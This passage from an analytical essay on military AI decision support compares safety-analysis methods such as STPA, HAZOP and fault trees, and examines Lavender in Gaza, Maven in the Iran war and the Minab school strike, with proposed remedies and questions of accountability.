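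| Officer | Reads the wrong label | The officer may give permission to fire at the wrong aircraft |
| Launcher | Does not respond when the officer withdraws permission | The missile leaves anyway |

Both methods are useful here, and any analysis should find the problem in the last row. But neither leads the analysts to the mismatch between the 20 per cent threshold and the 15-second rule, because the mismatch involves no failure. Suppose the threshold, working as designed, puts the hostile label on one civil aircraft in 200. If officers always follow the rule and find no other evidence, the post will fire at one civil aircraft in 200, which is 50 times the fault tree's predicted rate.

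A good fault-tree analyst who thought of the mismatch could add a branch for it. STPA makes analysts more likely to think of it by requiring them to write down what each controller believes and where the belief comes from. Thomas (2024) makes the related criticism that breaking a system down into its functions doesn't help analysts notice when a function is missing or unsafe as designed.

Leveson and Thomas trace the weakness to the assumptions behind analysing parts separately. This approach assumes that the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops, and that analysts can study the interactions in pairs. These assumptions hold well enough for many electromechanical systems, such as pumps and valves, for a fault tree's probabilities to be meaningful. They are false for the post, where the share of errors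 the officer misses depends on the deadline.

The handbook describes a real case in which software did what its designers intended. While Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was in a bad position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. A failure-mode table for that software might not have included the substitution, because it was an intended feature.

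### What comparisons of the methods found

Leveson and Thomas claimed in 2018 that STPA had done better than the older methods in every comparison. They said it found all the scenarios that those methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed, and that it took much less time and money. Their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details of some of these comparisons.

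Leveson's 2026 paper is more cautious. She writes that very few comparisons have been scientific, and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. Many used very simple systems, and they often compared experts in HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry, with beginners in STPA. She reasonably considers this mismatch unfair to STPA, but weak studies are also a poor basis for the earlier claim that STPA always performs better.

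In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant and considers what would happen if conditions deviated from the design, for instance if a pipe had no flow. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the best comparison of HAZOP and STPA. It examined the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, experienced specialists carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions but missed that a seal-gas supply valve had to close when another unit, the methanator, shut down. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team with at least a decade's experience of STPA analysed the same design without knowing about the fire.

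Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, and the researchers concluded that even this expert HAZOP had left important gaps. But the comparison was biased against HAZOP in one respect, because the plant had already had an incident that its HAZOP missed, which guaranteed at least one serious omission. A fair test would also include plants that had an incident after an STPA, and a HAZOP team would look for what the STPA had missed.

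Finding more scenarios also doesn't prove that a method prevents accidents. Suppose similar systems have one accident per 100 years of operation, and STPA halves that rate. After 1,000 years of operation in each group, there would be about ten accidents without STPA and five with it. If STPA had no effect, 15 accidents would still split at least that unevenly about 30 per cent of the time. Safety-critical systems rarely have enough accidents to show clearly whether STPA, fault trees or HAZOP prevents them. For now, the case for STPA depends mostly on its logic and on the flaws that teams have used it to find.

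The amount of work depends on the size of the system. The post has three controllers, and if each has two actions, the four standard types give 24 entries to consider. A system with 30 controllers and five actions each would give 600, before anyone had written a scenario. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can begin with an abstract diagram before there is a detailed design, when changes are cheap, and add detail only as the design develops. Leveson adds that late changes to requirements can make a whole project fail. This is a good argument for a new system, but it is less helpful to an army buying a finished AI product, because the army may be able to change only its own rules and training.

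Some applications of these ideas to AI so far have diagnosed harm after it happened. Dobbe applies a process model to the Dutch government's automated searches for fraud. In a scandal over childcare benefits, officials used a risk-classification system, and more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused. On Dobbe's account, a controller needs the power to act, a way of observing the process, a model of it and a goal that includes safety constraints. The Dutch system had the power to act, but it used illegitimate inputs, did not represent what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. Dobbe argues that if its designers had modelled the effect on families, they could have drawn up constraints against unjustified accusations, such as a proper way to contest them. The example shows that the method can cover legal and social harm, although it is easier to choose the right constraint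 after a scandal.

### How much depends on the analyst

No procedure can guarantee that analysts will think of the 20 per cent threshold. Thomas (2024) tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient, as with most techniques. STPA makes the work easier to check. Every scenario refers to an unsafe action, every unsafe action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so a second team can see why each item is there, although it is much harder for them to see what the first team left out.

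A list of common sources of trouble can help with that. The safety researcher Carl Macrae developed one, called SOTEC, by reanalysing the investigations of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. The letters stand for structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources of risk, where "epistemic" refers to what people know and don't know. The last two categories are useful additions to technology, people and doctrine. At the air-defence post, headquarters doesn't know what the label means, which is an epistemic problem. If officers were in the habit of not reporting odd labels, that would be a cultural problem, and it would keep headquarters from finding out.

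Analysts can use SOTEC's categories to decide where to look and STPA's procedure to work out what could go wrong there. However, Macrae drew the categories from a single crash, and another kind of accident might yield different ones.

### Adding alignment to the risk equation

STPA does not produce a probability of disaster. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, because she thinks software and people do not fail at random the way pumps do. A commander who can fix only one problem still has to choose which one. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause, but in the worked example the mislabelled regional flight, the tired officer, the broken transponder and the misunderstood label all lead to the same loss, so they would rank equally.

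Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to put the interaction of people, machine and organisation into the risk equation itself. The traditional equation describes risk as a set of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and its consequences:

*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}

Here *s* is the scenario, *f* its likelihood and *c* the harm. Flehmig and colleagues add a variable for socio-technical alignment, *STA*:

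*R* = *STA* × {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}

The variable can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged. Values below 1 mean that the parts fit together well and reduce the risk, while values above 1 mean that they fit badly and increase it. The value depends on three assessments: technical alignment, such as whether the operator can find out the AI's limits; human alignment, such as competence and trust; and organisational alignment, such as training and safety culture.

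Flehmig and colleagues illustrate the idea with the refuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether, within 200 seconds, leaking hydrogen will reach a concentration that can burn. Its warning lets operators act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Engineers then add two safeguards, one that monitors the AI and one that checks its inputs. In the traditional equation, these safeguards would typically lower the risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the safeguards could also raise the risk, because operators might not understand the monitor, their job becomes more complicated, and the organisation needs a procedure for when the AI, the monitor and the operator disagree.

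This is a useful warning, but the case contains no measured values, and the paper acknowledges that it is not a formal validation. The paper also doesn't specify how to combine the three assessments, except that all three must be good before *STA* can fall below 1, so strong training could not make up for an opaque machine. The paper builds this version of the non-compensation claim into its formula without testing it.

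The range of *STA* is also too narrow. It can at most double a risk, whereas the misunderstood label at the air-defence post made shooting at a civil aircraft 50 times as likely as the fault tree predicted. It would also multiply the risk of every scenario by the same amount, including a radar failure unrelated to the label. Analysts would do better to correct the likelihood of the affected scenario. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can reflect these factors in its existing terms, but worry that analysts will then neglect them. Their variable may therefore work best as a question that somebody must answer before the risk assessment is complete.

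### Analysis after the system enters service

An STPA completed before a system enters service can go out of date, as the tests of the Moerdijk catalyst did. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, propose SOTEF, a method that continues throughout a military AI system's life. It has four loops that run at different speeds. Governance, the slowest, sets laws and principles. Design turns these into requirements for people and machine, development builds the system and trains its users, and operation covers its use. Each loop sets limits for the faster ones and receives feedback from them.

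One example is a base in a city where attackers repeatedly drive car bombs at the gate. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that can shoot automatically inside a marked zone after a guard gives the order. Base staff cannot always avoid the zone, so the guns might hit bystanders, and the guard might misidentify a car. A legal review before deployment leads to requirements for the guard's screen and for what the guns do when something fails. Once the guns are in use, the organisation studies incidents and can change the training, the design or even the ethical guidelines.

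SOTEF also draws attention to the period between building a system and using it, when a unit configures it for a particular mission. Heijnen and colleagues say that debates often neglect this period and that methods for it are lacking. At the air-defence post, this is when someone would choose the alert level and check that the labelling threshold suits the local air traffic.

Feedback is of limited use when the first serious error can kill everyone on an airliner. The organisation would have to learn from smaller signs, which Leveson suggests looking for in the assumptions behind the original analysis. The Moerdijk plant could have had an indicator that warned of any change in the catalyst. The air-defence post could require a new review whenever the company changes the threshold or the airport opens a new route, without waiting for a near miss.

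The TNO method also requires a lot of cooperation between lawyers, soldiers, engineers, manufacturers and possibly citizens of the area where the system will operate. Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that some will lack the time or money to take part, and that the openness the method relies on is rare in practice. They were still adapting it to realistic cases to test it. It is therefore clearer what the loops add to STPA in theory than how well an army would maintain them.

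### Pfaff's measures of fit

When a classifier, a system that identifies objects, labels an aircraft "civil", someone can usually find out whether the label is right. An AI that says why the aircraft is approaching, or recommends a plan for dealing with it, is harder to assess, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel at the US Army War College, therefore accepts ordinary measures of reliability for classifiers only. For systems that make plans and predictions, he proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, models and data fits its surroundings.

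Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, sets out 13 measures in three groups.

| Kind of fit | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system presents the situation accurately and usefully | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; detection of anomalies and trends; representation of uncertainty; intelligibility |
| Inferential | Whether it leads to good explanations | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; action-guiding value |
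| Output and adaptive | Whether decisions are good and improve with feedback | Output quality; responsiveness to feedback; capacity to reassess |

Staff can calculate some of these. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged anomalies that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the system flags). If the system flags ten cases, six of them real anomalies, and there are eight real anomalies in total, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.67.

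Other measures depend on judgement. To assess plausibility, staff would list competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. To assess action-guiding value, they would combine the earlier inferential scores and compare them with the level of confidence the commander needs to act. Pfaff acknowledges that this level may be subjective, and that the measures account only partly for overall fit. Staff would repeat the scoring in each decision cycle and track the changes. A steady fall could show that the system no longer suits its surroundings, even if no single score is very meaningful.

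Compared with STPA, this method gives a commander something to monitor while the system runs. But it depends heavily on the people doing the scoring, who are part of the system they are assessing. If the staff at the air-defence post trusted the aid too much, they would probably rate its explanations as plausible and easy to understand. Someone outside the post could score a sample independently, preferably with access to information the aid did not use.

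Pfaff's standard also serves a different purpose, which is adapting faster than the enemy. He therefore considers a fit good enough if it is better than any competitor's. An air-defence post could meet that standard and still endanger every airliner using the nearby airport. Its commander would need a separate limit on the risk to civil aircraft, which can't be derived from any comparison with the enemy.

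## AI decision support in recent wars

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used AI mainly to choose what to attack, with officers approving the targets, sometimes long before a strike. This should give officers more time to check targets than the Patriot crews had in 2003. It is hard to know whether they had that time, because both militaries keep their records secret and most details come from anonymous officers and officials.

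### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that, by most accounts, rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The fullest account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100, based on signs such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

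The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. Its reply, which the Guardian published the same month, differs from the officers' account on the technology, the people and the doctrine.

| | Officers who spoke to Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Lavender predicts who is a militant, and a sample check found it about 90% accurate | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and is not a list of approved targets |
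| Review | Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Tempo and acceptable harm | Commanders pressed for more targets and accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Officers assess proportionality separately for each strike |

The 90 per cent accuracy figure came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army let officers adopt the lists wholesale. If the figure held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. But the figure depends on who counts as a militant. Abraham's sources said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, and that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers. As with sepsis, a looser definition can raise the measured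 accuracy of an unchanged model.

The accuracy figure also depends on the threshold, which the officers said moved up and down. Suppose 5 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring names are wrong, as are 16 per cent of the next 17,000. The whole list is still 90 per cent right, but about one in six of the names a commander adds by lowering the threshold is wrong.

Accounts of the data also differ. Abraham's sources described mass surveillance of Gaza's population. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, write that Lavender used publicly acquired data that people had labelled for civilian purposes. The military denies that the system makes predictions, so its reply doesn't help to decide between these accounts.

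The military and the officers could both be telling the truth about review, since the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A check that the target is a man would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take nearly 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working 12 hours a day could finish in 26 days. If the officers are right about the 20 seconds, commanders could have had the names checked much more thoroughly by adding staff or waiting a few weeks.

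The policy on acceptable harm would matter even if Lavender made no mistakes. The officers said that commanders sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior Hamas commander, and that another program, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a target had entered his family home. The military rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. But if the officers' account is right, even a perfect model would not have prevented strikes on houses full of relatives, because the policy allowed them.

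Israel has not published the logs that would settle much of this dispute. They would show the time spent on each name, the share of names that officers rejected and the threshold in force each day.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. Five people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post (2026) that both the American and Israeli militaries were using it against Iran. By 11 March, twelve days into the war, US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets.

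Maven also incorporated Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, according to press reports cited in a paper on military AI by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information quickly, while people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. His account probably describes the formal procedure accurately, but it doesn't specify how much those people knew about a target when they approved it.

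An earlier problem with Maven had a technical solution. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, its image recognition had been trained on pictures from the war in Afghanistan and was little use for following refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine. The programme added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The most serious known error in Iran had a different source. The target record was wrong, although the satellite images were good enough to show what had changed.

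### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* also gives Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children.

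In 2013 the Minab school building and a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base were one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military. In Leveson's terms, the commanders had a faulty process model, and the feedback that could have corrected it never reached them.

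The targeting software did have a more general safeguard. Three sources told CNN in July that it flagged records as years out of date and in need of checking. Antena 3 CNN's *Culisele atacului american*, a fuller version of that report in Romanian, adds that a target with a flagged record could go on the strike list only if a senior officer approved it. According to the sources, senior commanders approved these targets anyway to save time.

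Analysts had been hurrying to update thousands of records, starting with mobile targets and the greatest threats to American forces. That order made some sense, because a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building's use can change too, and the record on this one was more than ten years old.

The military also had fewer people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's finding that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts. ProPublica, citing former staff, reported that the administration had eliminated about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's civilian-harm mission, which once had around 200 people, and that Central Command later refilled a handful of its posts. Nobody has shown that a full team would have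 examined this record.

AI's part in the strike is less clear. In September Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal investigation. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an error of omission. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, Palantir built tools that look for such inconsistencies.

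The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile. Better software or training might have saved the school if staff were waiting for a warning that never came, but neither would have been enough if the warning came and commanders overrode it. Both accounts could be true of different people or programs, since a general notice that a record is old differs from an alert that the building has a playground. It is impossible to say which failure mattered more without the investigators' report.

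| Question | State of the evidence by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did an American missile hit the school? | Well supported, including by a preliminary military assessment |
| Had the site changed years before? | Established by satellite images |
| Did commanders override warnings about old data? | Alleged by anonymous sources |
| Did staff rely too much on Maven? | Alleged by anonymous officials; Palantir denies its software was at fault |
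| Did an AI system propose or prioritise the school as a target? | Unknown |
| Did Claude process information about the school? | Unknown |

The strike could have happened without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after target databases had failed to record the embassy's move and officials had approved the target in a hurry. AI may have increased the number of targets a staff could prepare at once. According to Hindustan Times, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had cut the time for finalising them. If software triples the number of targets while the number of analysts checking records stays the same, each record gets a third of the attention, even if the software makes no errors.

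### A system that advises on going to war

Lavender and Maven propose targets in wars already under way. Assaad and Williams examine what could go wrong if leaders used AI to help decide whether to start a war. They use a hypothetical example because, as far as they know, governments use AI for this decision only indirectly, through intelligence work.

In one example, one set of models monitors a network of sensors for departures from peacetime activity, such as missile launches or extra traffic on supply routes. A second set searches intelligence reports, news and transcripts for anything unusual. Together they produce a threat analysis for a leader. A third set combines this analysis with maps, information on military resources and predictions of the adversary's movements, and suggests how to use force. The leader also has human advisers and is free to ignore the system.

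Assaad and Williams describe three kinds of complexity in such a system. Interactive and nonlinear complexity arises because the parts depend on one another, so an error in one can spread to others and its effects may be hard to trace. For instance, the model of the adversary's movements was trained on peacetime civilian data. In a crisis the adversary moves differently, so the model predicts the wrong location and the system recommends an attack that would start a war without achieving anything else.

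Software complexity comes from models that learn from data and give probabilistic answers that people can't easily trace. Without knowing how the system reached an answer, a leader may trust it too much or too little. The usual remedy is to train users on where a system does well and badly, but nobody can rehearse enough real decisions about war to learn where those strengths and weaknesses are. Assaad and Williams add that a system's unpredictability stays within the bounds of its purpose and capabilities. This is true but not very reassuring, because a system built to recommend attacks can recommend a disastrous one without exceeding those bounds.

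Dynamic complexity concerns speed and scale, including the age of the data. Sensors report at different intervals and human sources usually take longer, so a single recommendation can combine data from several different times. Suppose a six-hour-old satellite image shows 40 tanks at a border and a drone now detects 40 tanks at a depot 100 kilometres away. A system that ignores the times could report 80 tanks, even if they were the same 40. The article appeared a month before the Minab missile strike, which relied on a record from the previous decade.

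The categories overlap, since unsuitable training data appears under both the first and the third. A hypothetical system also can't show how likely any of these failures is. It mainly shows that a system can mislead a leader who keeps full freedom to decide. A rule requiring a human decision would not prevent this.

Assaad and Williams recommend that before a government adopts an AI decision support system, trained experts conduct a formal safety review that could end in a decision not to proceed. If the government goes ahead, the reviewers should name events that would trigger a new assessment. Assaad and Williams also want the review to cover security, trust and liability, and want governments to document what the system does and what the people around it are responsible for. The triggers are probably the most useful of these recommendations. A rule to reopen a target record when satellite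 images show a new fence would have applied to Minab ten years before the strike.

### Remedies and the components they address

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed measures for commanders who use AI decision support. Americans for Responsible Innovation has made proposals to Congress that focus on what happens before a system reaches a commander.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Main component |
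|---|---|---|
| The commander sets when, where and in what context a unit may use the system | CSET | Doctrine |
| Operators get thorough training, with exams for those in lethal operations | CSET | People |
| Units go through regular certification | CSET | All three |
| Each unit has a responsible-AI officer, who also records errors and harm | CSET | People and doctrine |
| Developers show that a system meets set standards before they win a contract | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Technology |
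| A person has at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Doctrine |

CSET's limits on scope rest partly on a distinction between predicting physical events and predicting human behaviour. A model with good data can predict well where a shell will land, because physical laws govern its path. There is no accurate model of what an enemy general will do next, and little data on past wars from which to build one. A commander could therefore authorise a system to predict physical events and bar it from predicting human behaviour. Language models make such a limit harder to keep, because they will answer both kinds of question with the same confidence.

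A scope limit works only if commanders keep to it when they are in a hurry. Senior officers already had to approve old target records, which was a limit of this sort, but according to CNN they turned it into a formality on the first day of the war. A stricter version would let the commander accept an old record only after someone had looked at a recent image of the site. That would take time, but such images existed. Antena 3 CNN reports that images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

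Qualification could have helped with the other alleged failure, because an operator who has passed an exam on what Maven does and doesn't check is less likely to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data are current. The West Point results give this some support, although they concern wrong advice rather than missing warnings. Recurring certification would help more if examiners put a few out-of-date records into an exercise and watched whether anyone in the unit noticed. This would test the software, the staff and the approval rule together.

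The responsible-AI officer would resemble the safety officers that military units already have, and would report incidents to a higher authority. The officer's usefulness would depend largely on whether the post lasts. The civilian-harm teams had a similar purpose, and most of their staff were gone when the war began.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy deception are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It believes the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system. It wants Congress to require evidence on privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document would present this evidence and list training data, known failures and suitable uses.

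This argument has considerable merit, because a buyer has the most influence before signing, and a commander can't set sensible limits on a system without knowing where it fails. A demanding buyer might have caught the missing rate of climb on the Vincennes's displays. But in the paper's own example of Maven in Ukraine, people found and fixed a serious weakness after the system was in use. At Minab, the faulty record was in the military's own database, which it had failed to update. A certificate for Maven could usefully have stated that the software did not check the age of its sources, but it could not have certified that database. A certificate also can't cover what a commander does with a warning.

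The five-second rule addresses a different danger, since it would apply to autonomous engagements, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defensive systems that have no time to wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation defends the number with research suggesting that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this tested drivers taking over from automated cars, which is probably a poor guide to how long an officer needs to judge whether a man is a combatant. Abraham's sources had 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum, and described their role as little more than a stamp of approval.

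The paper also says that the operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. The inquiry's figure weakens the case for a time limit alone, since even a minute didn't help a crew with almost nothing to check the machine against. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that, besides time, operators need training, a clear interface and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

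### Who answers for a strike with many causes

Tracing a disaster to old data, separate databases, staff cuts, haste and misplaced trust can make it seem that nobody in particular was responsible. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, quotes no official accepting fault for Minab. One American official said the inquiry was delayed because the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible missteps. President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

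Regan's answer to this worry is that responsibility can attach to many people at different points, and it works better for Minab than it might seem. If CNN's sources are right, identifiable senior officers chose to accept the outdated records. Someone else was in charge of connecting the analysts' tool to the targeting database, someone decided how much time there would be to check targets, and Hegseth ordered the staff cuts. The involvement of several people doesn't reduce the responsibility of each. If two guards each leave one of two gates unlocked and a thief walks through both, each guard is fully answerable for his own gate.

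Assaad and Williams hold that only people can be at fault. They argue that software does not act of its own accord, and that if a machine ever decided to start a war, it would be because a person had allowed it to. Like the political theorist Toni Erskine, whom they follow on this point, they warn that describing AI in human terms helps people escape liability. They recommend locating failures by tracing the chain of responsibility from design to use.

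They are less consistent about who in the chain should be liable. They write that if the Soviet Union had gone to war over Petrov's false alarm, liability would ultimately have rested with whoever made the final decision to use force. Applied strictly, this would excuse the engineers whose satellites misidentified sunlight as missiles. It would also push blame towards the last person to act, such as the Patriot officer for whom an Army board recommended a reprimand. A fairer rule would judge the final decision-maker by what they knew or could have found out, and the others by what they built, approved or failed to pass on.

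States have legal duties of their own, so "only people" is also too narrow if it means only individuals. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require of an attacker. A war crime is harder to establish. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that the attack must have been wilfully directed at civilians or launched indiscriminately. Hindustan Times reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab, though the mission's findings are not binding. An officer who carelessly trusts an old record may therefore breach a duty without being a war criminal. This gap in individual liability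 does not depend on AI, but AI could make it matter more if it leads to more such mistakes.

Investigating who was at fault can also make it harder to prevent the next mistake. The military completed two quick stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike, Cohen reports, but by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which intelligence analysts study all the relevant evidence. An official said the independent investigation had replaced it. Other sources said both could have gone ahead, and that Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned in interviews, while American forces were still launching strikes. Commanders could have used that information when choosing new targets, whether or not anyone was punished.

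The Pentagon opened its formal investigation of the Iran school strike in March, after a preliminary assessment that the United States was at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released findings. Senior officials then planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials have described the investigation as all but complete for several months, while the Pentagon publicly maintains that it is continuing. The bill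 would therefore have little effect unless someone outside the Pentagon can decide when the 30 days begin.
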